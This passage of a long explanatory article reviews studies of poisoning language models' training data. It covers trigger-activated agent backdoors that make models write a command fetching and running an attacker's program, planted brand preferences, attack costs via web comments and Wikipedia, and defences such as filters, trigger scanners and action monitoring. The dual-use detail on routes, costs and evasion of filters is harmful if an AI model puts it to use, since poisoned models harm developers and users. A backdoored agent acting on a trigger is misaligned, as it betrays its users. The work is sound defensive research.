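of prompts. The actual figure was 10.5%, so the successes must have clustered on a small number of prompts. On those, about one attempt in six produced the command. Whether this backdoor works seems to depend heavily on the surrounding request.

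The team searched the agents' output for the command instead of letting them run it, then had another model check a sample of the matches. It judged that 98.5% of the sampled matches for the ordinary-text trigger and 93.7% of those for the rare string would have downloaded and run the attacker's program.

Clean training did not weaken the backdoor here, although it had in the simulated alignment test. With the ordinary-text trigger, the attack's success rate on the largest model averaged 30% after pretraining, ranging from 1% to 85% across runs. It rose to 92% after supervised fine-tuning and hardly changed in the two later stages. Hu and colleagues attribute the rise to the prompt format, which requires the model to respond as an agent. The pretrained model had not yet learned to do this, and fine-tuning taught it to while apparently leaving the planted association intact. A developer who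 tested only the pretrained model could therefore have missed the backdoor.

Tests of the finished agent would probably have missed it too. Without a trigger, the poisoned models wrote the command in at most 0.06% of attempts, and after pretraining their average benchmark scores were within one point of a clean model's at every size.

### What the agent experiment says about 250 documents

As in the 2024 experiment, every model behind the main results trained on the same amount of text, so those results can't show whether the poison count or the poison share matters. Hu and colleagues also made some single runs with less poison, in which the two smaller models trained on less data (15 billion and 40 billion tokens), roughly in proportion to their size. The table shows how often the finished agents wrote the command at least once in 32 attempts. A dash means the team reported no such run.

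| Trigger | Poisoned documents | 0.6 billion parameters, 15 billion tokens | 1.7 billion parameters, 40 billion tokens | 4 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare string | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |
| Rare string | 2,500 | 0.1% | – | 1.4% |
| Rare string | 50,000 | 0.6% | 20.8% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary text | 250 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary text | 2,500 | 0.0% | 0.0% | – |

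With 250 poisoned documents, none of the five agents wrote the command in about 32,000 attempts each. That number was enough to make models produce gibberish, but not to produce this behaviour with these documents.

However, the agent experiment used shorter documents, averaging about 200 tokens, so 250 of them contained only about 50,000 tokens, compared with 420,000 in the 2025 study. The run with 2,500 documents, a poison share of 0.0005%, was closer to the 2025 dose, at about 500,000 tokens. In that run, the largest model wrote the command at least once on about 14 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger, and in 0.07% of individual attempts. It never wrote the command on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real. But the attack was far from dependable, and the result comes from a single run.

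The row with 50,000 documents comes closest to testing the count rule. The three success rates should be similar if only the count matters, or fall from left to right if only the share matters, because the share drops from 0.07% to 0.01%. The actual rates of 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% fit neither prediction, but chance could easily produce this pattern. Even at the full dose, success rates ranged from 3.8% to 20.0% across three runs of the largest model that differed only in their random seed.

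Researchers tested the more dangerous trigger, ordinary text, on the largest model with only two amounts of poisoned data: 250 documents and about 500,000. The number needed for a working attack could be anywhere in that range, so a developer can't assume that 250 documents are enough for a harmful backdoor, or that an attacker would need hundreds of thousands.

### A brand preference that faded

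Three months before the agent study, another pretraining experiment found that the effects of poisoning largely faded during post-training, especially in larger models. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Victoria Graf and colleagues planted a preference for one of two competing companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. The poison had no trigger, so it was meant to affect every comparison of the two.

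The team trained five models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each on about 40 tokens per parameter, and then fine-tuned them on clean chat and safety data. To measure the preference, they took statements favouring the attacker's company, swapped the two company names, and checked which version the model gave a higher probability. A score of 50% means no preference. The table shows how far a poison share of 0.1% moved the score compared with a clean model of the same size, averaged over three pairs of companies.

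| Parameters | Shift after pretraining | Shift after fine-tuning | Part of the shift that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 points | 7.4 points | 40% |
| 150 million | 20.1 points | 5.6 points | 28% |
| 260 million | 19.6 points | 4.9 points | 25% |
| 709 million | 20.7 points | 0.9 points | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 points | 2.6 points | 14% |

The pretrained models all shifted by about the same amount, but the larger ones lost more of the shift during fine-tuning. The test used only 20 new statements for each pair of companies, so the difference between 0.9 and 2.6 points probably means little, though the overall decline is clearer.

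Graf and colleagues also tried poison shares of 0.01% and 0.001%, so their models can be roughly compared by the amount of poison each received. The 709-million-parameter model trained on about 11 times as much text as the smallest one, so it received about the same amount of poison at 0.001% as the smallest did at 0.01%.

| Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Poison share | Shift after pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
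| 260,000 | 65 million | 0.01% | 9.5 points |
| 280,000 | 709 million | 0.001% | 11.1 points |
| 2.6 million | 65 million | 0.1% | 18.6 points |
| 2.8 million | 709 million | 0.01% | 17.6 points |

The effect was about the same within each pair of models, even though their poison shares differed tenfold. But at an equal share of 0.001%, the smallest model shifted by 3.0 points and the larger one by 11.1. The amount of poison predicts these results better than its share does, although the fit is loose. The 150-million-parameter model shifted by 16.0 points after about 600,000 poisoned tokens, while the largest shifted by only 11.2 after 520,000.

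This is unexpected if backdoors resist dilution because clean text never contains the trigger. The poison here had no trigger, and ordinary web pages certainly mention Boeing and Airbus. Perhaps few of them say outright which is better, so little clean text directly contradicted the poison. The larger models were also trained on more clean data, so their faster learning could have hidden some dilution.

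### Why size helped one attack and hurt the other

In the agent experiment, the 4-billion-parameter model was the most vulnerable after post-training, while in the brand experiment the smallest models retained the most poisoned behavior. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments' designs differ in many ways.

The type of behaviour may explain much of the difference in how well backdoors survive post-training. Clean post-training is unlikely to correct a rule about a rare string or a particular kind of file path, because its data seldom or never includes such examples. A brand preference, however, slightly biases answers to a common type of question. Chat and safety data may teach models to give balanced answers to such questions, and if larger models learn this more thoroughly, they will lose more of the bias.

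Differences in ability may also explain some of the size effect in the agent experiment. An attack counted as a success only if the agent wrote a complete command correctly, which a larger model is more likely to do. The 2024 jailbreaking attack failed for a similar reason. The brand experiment didn't require a model to write anything, since the researchers only compared the probabilities of finished statements.

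The measures also differ. One counts a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts succeeds, so it picks up behaviour that is rare on any single attempt, whereas the brand score averages over small preferences. Graf and colleagues also tested pretrained models in the same format as the poison but fine-tuned models in a chat format, so the change of format could explain part of the apparent fading.

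The poisoned texts also differed in variety. Graf and colleagues used 40 short texts for each pair of companies, so at the 0.1% share each text must have appeared more than a thousand times. The agent experiment used hundreds of thousands of different documents, which may have taught a more general association. Ordinary prose was more durable than imitation conversations in the agent experiment, by 92.7% to 3.2% in the largest model with the ordinary-text trigger. But in the brand experiment, poison without any question-and-answer labels had almost no effect on the two largest models after fine-tuning, with shifts of 0.1 and −0.3 points.

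The contrast is sharper given how much poison each model received. Hu and colleagues gave all three sizes the same amount, but in the brand experiment the largest model received 20 times as much as the smallest and still kept less of the effect. The number of post-training stages is unlikely to explain the difference, because the agent's backdoor was already at full strength after supervised fine-tuning, the only stage that Graf and colleagues used. The model sizes in the two studies also overlap only between about 0.6 and 1.3 billion parameters. Planting both behaviours in the same models and giving them the same post-training would show how much of the disagreement comes from the behaviour.

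### Harder behaviours in fine-tuning experiments

Most other tests of complex backdoors skip pretraining and train the behaviour directly into an existing model. They provide evidence about which kinds of training remove a backdoor and which behaviours need more examples, but they can't show what effect a few poisoned web pages would have in pretraining data.

Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied agents that repair software. In their scenario, an attacker supplies a model backdoored to send a file of passwords to an outside server, and an unsuspecting developer trains it further. Before that training, the backdoor worked in every triggered test. Clean supervised fine-tuning reduced its success rate to 8%, 20% and 7% in models with 3 billion, 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. Subsequent reinforcement learning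 barely changed those rates, which ended at 7%, 20% and 8%.

Reinforcement learning also had little effect on the backdoor in the agent pretraining experiment. This makes sense if the training tasks don't contain the trigger, because the model then never shows the malicious behaviour and never loses reward for it. Supervised fine-tuning brought out this backdoor but weakened the one studied by Zhan and colleagues. They had planted theirs in models that could already act as agents, so fine-tuning had no hidden ability to reveal. They also found that an attacker could prepare the 7-billion-parameter model in advance so that the backdoor still worked 76% of the time after all the developer's training. To do this, the attacker would need control of the model itself, which someone who can only publish web pages doesn't have.

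A more complicated trigger can raise the number of samples needed. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) tested triggers of one to ten strings, all of which had to appear in the prompt. With nine strings, some training runs failed to learn the backdoor accurately enough from 10,000 samples, and with ten, most failed.

Results can also vary widely near the minimum number of poisoned samples. Pallakonda and colleagues, whose tool-using backdoor never took hold with fewer than 750 poisoned samples, trained four models on identical data near the point where the backdoor began to work. The models differed only in their random seed, but the backdoor's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%. When poisoned samples outnumbered clean ones, most of the backdoored models also misbehaved without the trigger, which would make them easy to catch. An attacker who poisons web text doesn't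 face this problem, because clean text always vastly outnumbers the poison.

For some harmful behaviours, the number of poisoned examples does not by itself predict their effect. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples of an assistant cheating on tasks, under an instruction that told it only to satisfy the grading program. They then asked the model unrelated questions under the same instruction. When all 970 training examples showed cheating, it gave harmful or hostile answers 6.7% of the time, about as often as before fine-tuning. When only a fifth of the examples (about 194) showed cheating and the rest were clean answers under a normal instruction, the rate rose to 15.7%. The smaller number had a larger effect because the clean examples taught the model to connect the bad behaviour with the instruction.

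Changing a model's general character through pretraining text may be even less predictable. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added large amounts of text about AI systems to pretraining data. After identical post-training, a model trained on extra text about well-behaved AI gave misaligned answers in 9% of tests, compared with 34% for a model trained on the unaltered data. A model trained on extra text about badly behaved AI also ended up less misaligned than the one trained on unaltered data. Other ways of adding such text did cause lasting harm, so an attacker who wanted a generally malicious model would have to train models to find out which kind of text has which effect.

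## What does the result do to an attacker's costs?

To poison a model through web text, an attacker has to write the text, get it into the dataset, and make its effect last until people use the model. The 2025 result means the attacker has less text to write, though writing it already took little effort. Getting the text into the dataset is easier only because less of it has to get in. The result provides little evidence about how hard it is to make the effect last.

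The cost of access comes down to a division. If the dataset must contain n poisoned documents, and p is the inclusion probability (the chance that text placed on a web page ends up in a final training dataset), the attacker needs about

attempts = n ÷ p.

The study measured n. Souly and colleagues put their documents directly into the training data, so for them p was 1.

### Writing the text

The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, give a price of $2.50 per million tokens for text sent to OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Text that a model writes costs more. At ten times that price, generating the whole set would cost about $10. The gibberish documents would cost even less, because they consist of copied passages and random tokens.

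At the same price, a 0.1% share of the largest model's training data, or about 155,000 documents, would cost $6,500. For a model trained on 11 trillion tokens, the same share would cost about $275,000. Most individuals couldn't pay that much, but a government could. Anthropic rightly calls writing 250 documents trivial compared with writing millions. A well-funded attacker could still afford to generate millions with a language model, but getting them into the training data would be much harder.

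### Could one long page replace 250 documents?

Anthropic argues that the finding is of limited use to attackers because their main problem was getting control of any text that would end up in a training dataset, rather than the number of documents. An attacker who could guarantee the inclusion of one web page could always make that page longer.

Lengthening a page helps much less if the attacker needs to poison a fixed percentage of the data. A single page would need 260 million tokens, or roughly a gigabyte of text, to make up 0.1% of the largest model's dataset. A page of 420,000 tokens, about as long as three novels, is at least conceivable. The argument is therefore strongest if a fixed amount of poison is enough, as the study found.

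Even then, one page may not have the same effect as 250 documents. Training software cuts long texts into samples, which hold 2,048 tokens each for Pythia, so a page of 420,000 tokens would produce about 205. If the software shuffles these samples through the whole dataset, the model trains on them in about 200 separate gradient steps, and the page is a fair substitute for the documents.

If the poisoned samples stay together, they all fit into one Pythia batch of 1,024, and the model takes only one training step on them. That may be too few if, as Souly and colleagues suspect, learning a backdoor takes a certain number of steps on poisoned data. The clean text that follows could also weaken what the model learned. The team did not test putting all the samples on one long page.

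Developers usually filter entire documents, often by length and repetition, so one decision could also remove all the poison if it were on a single page. Some of 250 separate documents might survive the same filters. In its example, Anthropic assumes that inclusion is guaranteed, so this difficulty doesn't arise.

The argument applies better to an attacker who controls a whole website, because a site can have many separate pages. It doesn't apply to someone who can only add short passages to other people's pages. They can't make the page longer, so they need more attempts for every additional document.

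### What access cost in 2023

The best-known estimates of what it costs to gain access to training data come from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. They studied image datasets that consist of captions and web addresses, from which each user downloads the pictures. Some of the addresses were on expired domains, so anyone who bought those domains could have supplied different pictures. They calculated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two datasets with hundreds of millions of images.

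For LAION-400M, 0.01% is about 41,000 images, at roughly 0.15 cents each. Images whose captions suit an attacker's purpose cost more. In a simulated attack with a budget of $1,000, the team replaced 1,000 of these, or 0.00025% of the dataset. The trained model then put a chosen image into the wrong category in 60% of trials.

Carlini and colleagues bought some of the domains to count downloads, but they never supplied altered images. They also looked for signs that anyone had already used the method and found none. After they warned the maintainers, six of the datasets added digital fingerprints that let users detect a changed image. The $60 price is therefore out of date, and it applied to images rather than text.

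For text, Carlini and colleagues examined Wikipedia, which dataset builders usually obtain as periodic snapshots. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a snapshot can preserve an edit they haven't yet caught. The team estimated from past edits, without making any of their own, that an attacker could have got malicious edits into 6.5% of the documents in an English Wikipedia snapshot. They expected editing limits and IP address bans to keep a real attacker below that figure, and they told Wikipedia about the weakness before publishing.

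The estimate also puts the chance that a single edit would succeed at 6.5%, so getting 250 edits into a snapshot would take about 3,850 attempts. Poisoning 6.5% of an encyclopedia with more than six million articles would require successful edits to some 400,000 of them. Editing limits and bans are well suited to stopping a campaign of that size. They may still stop one with a few thousand edits, but the attacker's task is much smaller if only the number of poisoned documents matters.

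### The odds for a public comment

Wikipedia makes up only 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a recent open training dataset. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* examined poisoning through visitors' comments on articles and blog posts, a route that reaches far more of the web. Graf and colleagues searched about 182,000 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies most of the text in many training datasets. They then simulated adding a comment and ran the pages through Dolma 3's filters.

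| Stage | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives text extraction | 71.9% |
| The page passes basic rules on length, repetition and similar features | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filters | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The last three stages together let through 5.5% of the pages that reach them. The inclusion probability is therefore

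p = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%.

To get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, an attacker would need attempts on 250 ÷ 0.0013, or roughly 190,000 pages.

Most of these attempts would end immediately because 96.6% of the pages have no comment section, so the attacker would post about 6,400 comments. In a separate count by the same team, only 23% of pages with comments accepted posts without an account. An attacker without an account would have to look through more than 800,000 pages to post 6,400 comments.

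The real number of comments could be much higher, because the estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators. The team replaced existing comments in saved copies of pages instead of posting on live websites. If filters and moderators removed nine comments in ten, the attacker would need to post about 64,000 instead of 6,400. The estimate also assumes that a developer crawls the same pages as Common Crawl and filters them as the makers of Dolma 3 did.

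Another difficulty is that the comments were short, averaging 37.5 words. At that length, 250 of them contain about 12,500 tokens, 3% as much text as the poisoned documents in the 2025 study. Nobody has shown that so little text can plant a backdoor. If the amount of text matters as well as the number of documents, the attacker might need about 8,400 comments in the dataset. The table shows how the number of attempts changes with the number of documents needed, if p stays at 0.13%.

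| Poisoned documents needed | Basis for the number | Pages to try |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | The smaller number that worked in the 2025 study | 190,000 |
| 8,400 | Short comments with as much text as those 250 documents | 6.5 million |
| 155,000 | A 0.1% share of the largest model's training data | 120 million |

For this kind of attacker, whose access is a matter of chance, needing 250 documents instead of 155,000 cuts the number of attempts by a factor of more than 600. Anthropic's claim that attackers were limited mainly by access is still correct, but needing fewer documents makes that access easier to get.

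Better wording doesn't seem to make poisoned comments much more likely to get through the filters. Graf and colleagues had a language model revise comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, and survival did not rise significantly. Pages with their original comments passed the filters 7.2% of the time, close to the 5.5% for pages with poisoned ones. A few dozen words rarely change whether a whole page passes, so the result depends mostly on the rest of the page.

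Advertisements show how much the route matters. Like comments, they let outsiders put text on other people's pages, and advertising networks distribute them automatically. The team found more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl's saved pages but no text advertisements. Almost all the slots were empty because advertisements load only when a browser runs the page's code. When the team loaded 10,000 pages in a browser, most advertisements appeared in separate frames whose text did not become part of the page. The little text that appeared came from the advertising systems, not from advertisers. The probability of inclusion is therefore practically zero, so needing 250 documents instead of 250,000 doesn't help an attacker who uses this route.

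### What crawlers have already collected

Some opponents of AI already serve generated text to the programs that collect training data. Their tools provide evidence from the live web, which the comment study could not. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) checked eight public websites that Reddit users had named as sources of such text. Between January and June 2026, Common Crawl stored 564 different generated documents from three of these sites, including 495 from a single site.

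This supports Anthropic's view of an attacker with a website, since one site got 495 documents, almost twice 250, into a major archive within six months. But filtering can keep archived pages out of a training dataset. The researchers also checked FineWeb, an open dataset built from earlier Common Crawl data. Common Crawl had stored 36 of the site's pages in two monthly crawls, and the researchers found one in the portions of FineWeb that came from those crawls. When they ran the site's 2026 pages through a reconstruction of FineWeb's filters, 3.0% passed. At that rate, about 15 of the 495 documents would reach the dataset.

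The odds depend heavily on the developer's filters. The team tested text from another of these tools, which generates fluent technical prose with deliberate errors, and compared it with an unfiltered sample of Common Crawl.

| Filters used for | Fluent text with errors that passed | Ordinary crawled pages that passed |
|---|---|---|
| C4 | 50.8% | 15.3% |
| FineWeb | 13.0% | 8.7% |
| DCLM-baseline | 0.1% | 0.2% |

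The erroneous text passed the filters more often than ordinary pages in two of the three cases, partly because only 28% of the ordinary pages were in English. The filters selected text by language and format, not accuracy. The strictest filters removed almost all of the erroneous text, but also nearly all of the ordinary pages. With those filters, an attacker would need more attempts, but poison would not necessarily make up a smaller share of the finished dataset.

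The pass rate for the same text varied about 500-fold, so an estimate based on Dolma 3 alone could be far too high or too low for another developer. These tools also provide evidence only about access. Their operators weren't trying to plant a backdoor with a trigger, as far as the study describes, and Zhang, Jiang and colleagues did not train any models on the output.

### Why gibberish is a poor guide to cost

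The estimate of 190,000 pages combines results from two kinds of poison. The 250 documents contained gibberish, but the 0.13% figure comes from comments written as fluent questions and answers. Gibberish would probably get through the filters less often, and fluent poison may need more than 250 documents to work.

The gap becomes much wider if a developer rewrites web text before training on it, as some do by using a language model to turn messy pages into clearer prose. Graf and colleagues tested how this affects the four attacks from the 2024 experiment. They inserted each type of poison into at least 250 pages that had already passed the filters, then had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrite every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia. The last column of the table extends the earlier division to include rewriting, keeping the target of 250 documents for comparison.

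| Poison | What had to survive | Survived rewriting | Pages to try for 250 documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | The trigger and the gibberish | 1.2% | 16 million |
| Repeating the prompt after a trigger | The exact repetition | 1.0% | 19 million |
| Answering harmful requests after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% | 2.9 million |
| False or one-sided claims | The claim | 65.3% | 290,000 |

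Rewriting removed nearly all the gibberish, but about two thirds of the plain claims remained, such as the claim that one company is better than its rival. As instructed, the rewriting model kept the meaning of each paragraph and dropped whatever looked like an error. It therefore removed random characters but often kept confidently worded false statements.

In the attack meant to make models answer harmful requests, the content of the harmful answer survived in 70% of the rewritten documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%. A trigger's rarity probably protects it from dilution, but it also makes the trigger look like a mistake when a model tidies up the text. The team did not test triggers made of ordinary text, which might survive more often.

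Some developers don't rewrite their data, and those who also train on the original pages would leave the poison in those pages. The results come from one rewriting model and one set of instructions, but they show that the poison that is easiest to write and measure can be the hardest to get into a dataset. Plain false claims are easier to get in, but clean text can contradict them, so the 250-document figure may not apply to them.

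### Making the effect last

An attacker also has to plan for post-training. With 2,500 poisoned documents, Hu and colleagues got a backdoor that barely worked in their largest agent. At an inclusion probability of 0.13%, an attacker would have to try to poison about 1.9 million pages to get that many documents included. Anthropic acknowledges that designing poison to withstand post-training is an obstacle for attackers.

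An attacker who can only publish on the web gets little feedback. The developer collects and filters the text and trains the model out of the attacker's sight, and the attacker can't test the result until the model is available. If the attack fails, the attacker may not know whether the documents never reached the dataset, the model never learned the backdoor, or post-training removed it.

An attacker could get some answers by testing the attack on their own models, but this costs far more than writing the poisoned text. Graf and colleagues trained their 1.3-billion-parameter model for about nine hours on four machines with Nvidia H100 chips. If each machine held the usual eight chips, that is 288 chip-hours, or about $860 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour. Pretraining the largest model in the agent experiment took about six times as much computation, or roughly $5,000 at the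 same rate, not counting post-training. The attacker would need several such runs, because results varied widely between models that differed only in their random seed.

Testing an attack on small models first could also mislead the attacker, because the agent backdoor survived post-training better in larger models, while the brand preference survived less well.

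## Why did the authors publish, and does their case hold?

The 250-document study could encourage attackers, since it suggests that poisoning a language model takes far less text than earlier work assumed. Souly and colleagues acknowledge in their ethics statement that publication could make malicious actors more likely to attempt data poisoning, but they judge that the benefits outweigh the risk. Anthropic reaches the same conclusion in its announcement. UK AISI says only that it released the results to raise awareness and spur others to protect their models.

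### The reasons they gave

Several of the reasons for publishing concern how little the paper helps attackers. The gibberish backdoor came from the 2024 study by Zhang and colleagues, and earlier work had already argued that poisoning web data was practical. The team released no code or data and showed no end-to-end attack. Anthropic adds that attackers' main problem was already getting access to the training data, and that they would still have to get past post-training and any targeted defences.

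These reasons differ in strength. The method was already public, but the paper's main finding, the number of poisoned documents needed, was new. Withholding the code protects little, because the documents are so simple that a programmer could recreate them from the written description. The access argument is only partly right, since an attacker who needs fewer documents also needs fewer attempts to place them. The lack of an end-to-end attack is a stronger reason. Someone who copied the experiment exactly could not be sure that the backdoor would reach a user, and if it did, it would only make the model produce gibberish.

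The team also argues that defenders should not be caught off guard by attacks they thought were impossible, and that they need defences that work even when the number of poisoned samples stays the same as datasets grow. The study removes a reason for thinking larger models are safer from poisoning, even if the figure of 250 doesn't carry over to other backdoors.

Anthropic's most general argument for publishing is that poisoning is "somewhat defense-favored". The attacker has to choose the poisoned samples first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the trained model and adapt. If this is right, publicity should help defenders more than attackers.

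### Does moving second help?

Developers have an advantage because they act after the attacker. Poisoned text has to stay in a dataset until a developer trains on it, and the attacker can't revise the copy that a crawler has already stored. If researchers invent a better detector a year later, every developer who still holds the data can use it. Most software companies lack this advantage because attackers can study their products after release.

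How much the advantage helps defenders depends on what they can find by inspection. They have to search trillions of tokens for perhaps a few hundred thousand poisoned ones, without knowing the trigger or what the attacker wants. Souly and colleagues sort existing defences against backdoors into five groups. Defenders can look for suspicious strings in prompts, try to reconstruct the trigger, alter prompts to disable a trigger, retrain or prune the model, or compare its internals with those of clean models. None of these involves examining the training data. The team lists data filtering as a direction for future work, so their argument relied partly on a defence they had not tested.

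An attacker can also try more than once, because developers collect fresh data for each new model. Someone who learns of a new defence can publish different text for the next crawl. Graf and colleagues point out that the makers of open datasets publish their sources and filtering tools, which lets an attacker study them in advance. They also warn that repairing a poisoned model may require retraining it from scratch. If the developer has released the model for download, users may keep running the poisoned copies.

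### How much must a filter catch?

A fixed count gives filters a clear target. In the 2025 study, 100 poisoned documents failed to plant the backdoor at every model size. If N poisoned documents would otherwise enter the dataset and a filter catches a share r of them, N × (1 − r) remain. To leave no more than 100, the filter needs

r ≥ 1 − 100 ÷ N.

| Poisoned documents before filtering | Share the filter must catch to leave 100 |
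|---|---|
| 250 | 60% |
| 500 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 2,500 | 96% |
| 25,000 | 99.6% |

To leave fewer than 100 poisoned documents, the filter has to catch slightly more than these shares. With 250 documents this is fairly easy, since a filter that missed a third of them would leave only 83. With 2,500, it has to catch more than 96%, and every tenfold increase in poison cuts the share it can miss to a tenth. This is why Hu and colleagues say that filters need near-perfect recall, which means catching nearly all of the poison.

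A filter that catches 90% of poisoned documents forces an attacker to plant ten times as many, whether the attack depends on their count or their share of the training data. An attacker who needs 250 documents to get through would have to plant 2,500, while one who needs 0.1% of the largest model's data, or 155,000 documents, would have to plant 1.55 million. The filter would therefore stop most attackers if the share matters, but may only inconvenience them if the count does.

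The target of 100 is also less reliable than it looks in the table. It comes from one backdoor and one set of training settings, and in the fine-tuning experiments 20 poisoned samples were enough at a high learning rate. Developers also can't count ordinary curation towards the required recall, because the estimate of 190,000 attempts to get 250 documents into the training data already accounts for the documents that curation removes.

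False alarms limit what a developer can learn from a filter. A dataset of 15 trillion tokens holds about 15 billion documents if they average 1,000 tokens. A filter that wrongly flagged 1% of them would pick out 150 million clean documents along with, at best, all 250 poisoned ones. Only one flagged document in 600,000 would be poisoned, so nobody could check them by hand. The developer could delete everything flagged, since losing 1% of the data would do little harm, but would still not know whether anyone had attempted an attack.

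### What filters have caught so far

The best recent figures come from data that combines text with images. *TraceGuard* (2026) reports a filter that caught an average of 98.4% of the poison across 19 poisoned datasets and removed 5.4% of the clean data. At that rate, 40 of 2,500 poisoned documents would remain. The filter never caught less than 90% of the poison, but at 90%, 250 of the 2,500 would remain, which was enough to backdoor the models in the 2025 study. The two studies used different data and attacks, so this comparison is only arithmetic. The strongest competing filter caught 46.9% on average and removed 23% of the clean data. It would leave 133 of 250 poisoned documents, which is between the number that failed in 2025 and the number that worked.

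Detectors have done much worse on text that reads naturally. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested three text anomaly detectors on different parts of poisoned fine-tuning examples. Most combinations of detector and part found no poison, and the highest recall was 40%, which would leave 150 of 250 poisoned documents undetected. The poisoned examples looked like ordinary questions and answers on their subject, so there was little anomaly to detect. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 defences that work on fine-tuning data. None reliably removed the poison, although audits of the trained model sometimes revealed that an attack had taken place.

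Filtering therefore works best against the kind of poison the 2025 study used, because random tokens are easy to tell from prose. Hu and colleagues used ordinary-looking technical documents, which are much harder to filter, but their backdoor also seemed to need more of them.

### Controlling where text comes from

A developer can avoid having to recognise poison by restricting which text gets into the dataset. Hu and colleagues suggest preferring trusted sources and giving anonymous web text less weight. Graf and colleagues make three more specific proposals, based on their study of visitors' comments:

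- Software that extracts text from web pages could treat comments separately from the main page, and either remove them or filter them more strictly.
- Developers could give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account.
- They could compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as a higher risk.

The first proposal looks the most practical, because software can recognise a comment far more easily than a malicious claim. In the team's sample, 85.2% of pages with comments used WordPress, so a few rules might cover most of them. If a developer removed 95% of comments, a poisoned comment's chance of entering the dataset would fall from 0.13% to 0.0065%, and an attacker would have to try about 3.8 million pages instead of 190,000 to get 250 included.

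Removing all comments would also remove much useful text. Discussion forums and question-and-answer sites consist almost entirely of what visitors write, and they are a good source of explanations and everyday language. A developer could instead filter comments more strictly, but would then again have to tell poisoned text from harmless text. Comparing crawls has a similar weakness, since nearly all new comments are harmless.

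Website owners can also help by requiring accounts, limiting how fast anyone can post and removing repetitive comments. These measures also keep out spam, so owners have their own reason to adopt them.

None of this stops an attacker who owns a website. A developer could counter that attacker by limiting how many documents come from any one site, or by leaving out sites with no established history. The attacker would then need many sites to get 250 documents into the dataset, which costs money and leaves more traces. These measures also favour large, established publishers over small ones, so they would change what the model learns.

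### Looking for triggers in a trained model

Anthropic also expects defenders to inspect the model itself. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner that does this without prior knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. The scanner needs the model's weights, so an outsider can't use it on a model that a company offers only as an online service.

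The scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poisoning data. It first prompts the model to output fragments of its training text, then searches them for suspicious strings. It scores each string by its effect on the model and ranks the most likely triggers. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output less random because it commits the model to the attacker's response. The search is easier because an incomplete trigger often works too, and in some models a single token was enough.

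According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. It also recovered a working trigger from most of the six models that had learned to write insecure code. With only 13 clean models tested, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 20%. The models had 270 million to 14 billion parameters, about the same range as in the 250-document study.

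The backdoors in that study may be harder for such a scanner to find. The scanner looks for output that becomes less random after the trigger, but gibberish makes it more random. Microsoft also says its method works best when the trigger leads to one fixed response, and the German backdoor changes only the language, so the text can still vary. In Pythia, further clean training also taught the model to ignore phrases that only resembled the trigger, which would make similar phrases less useful to a scanner. The agent backdoor is closer to what the scanner detects best because its trigger leads to a fixed command.

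Other researchers have tried to narrow the search without finding the exact trigger. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests a model that repeats a hateful phrase when a prompt opens with a marker containing the word "deployment". The method's top group of suspicious prompts consisted of phrases about deployment, but none of them set off the backdoor. In another model, a quotation from *Romeo and Juliet* unlocked harmful answers, and the method pointed towards role play in archaic language. A human tester could use these results to decide which prompts to try next.

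Developers who already know the trigger can study how the backdoor works inside the model. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that had been backdoored to switch from English to French or German. It separated the models' internal activity into features, some of which distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. These features didn't always control the response, but switching off certain others suppressed the change of language. This suggests a way to disable a backdoor without retraining the whole model.

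*Compositional Threat Analysis* also describes simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity and predict when it is about to misbehave. In models that researchers had backdoored on purpose, the classifiers ranked a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time, in some tests without any information about the trigger. An attacker who knew about such a classifier might be able to train a model to evade it, but someone who can only publish web pages doesn't control training in that way.

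Besides rejecting the model, a developer who recovered a trigger could search the dataset for it to find the remaining poisoned documents and the pages they came from. The developer could also train the model on examples that contradict the backdoor, which weakened it quickly in the 2025 fine-tuning experiments. Acting after the attacker does help the defender here, because the attacker can't change documents that are already in the dataset.

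Another possible defense is further training on curated, clean data. Vasilios Mavroudis told Nolan that the team had preliminary evidence that this helps weaken what a model has learned from poisoned data, which fits the fading they measured in Pythia. But relying on it is risky, because clean fine-tuning made the backdoor in the agent study far more active.

### Checking an agent's actions before they run

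Hu and colleagues doubt that any developer can guarantee clean data and consider it more practical to monitor what an agent does. Whatever the trigger is, the agent has to produce a command before it can cause harm, and a separate program can examine that command first. They list several measures:

- running the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions
- allowing only commands on an approved list
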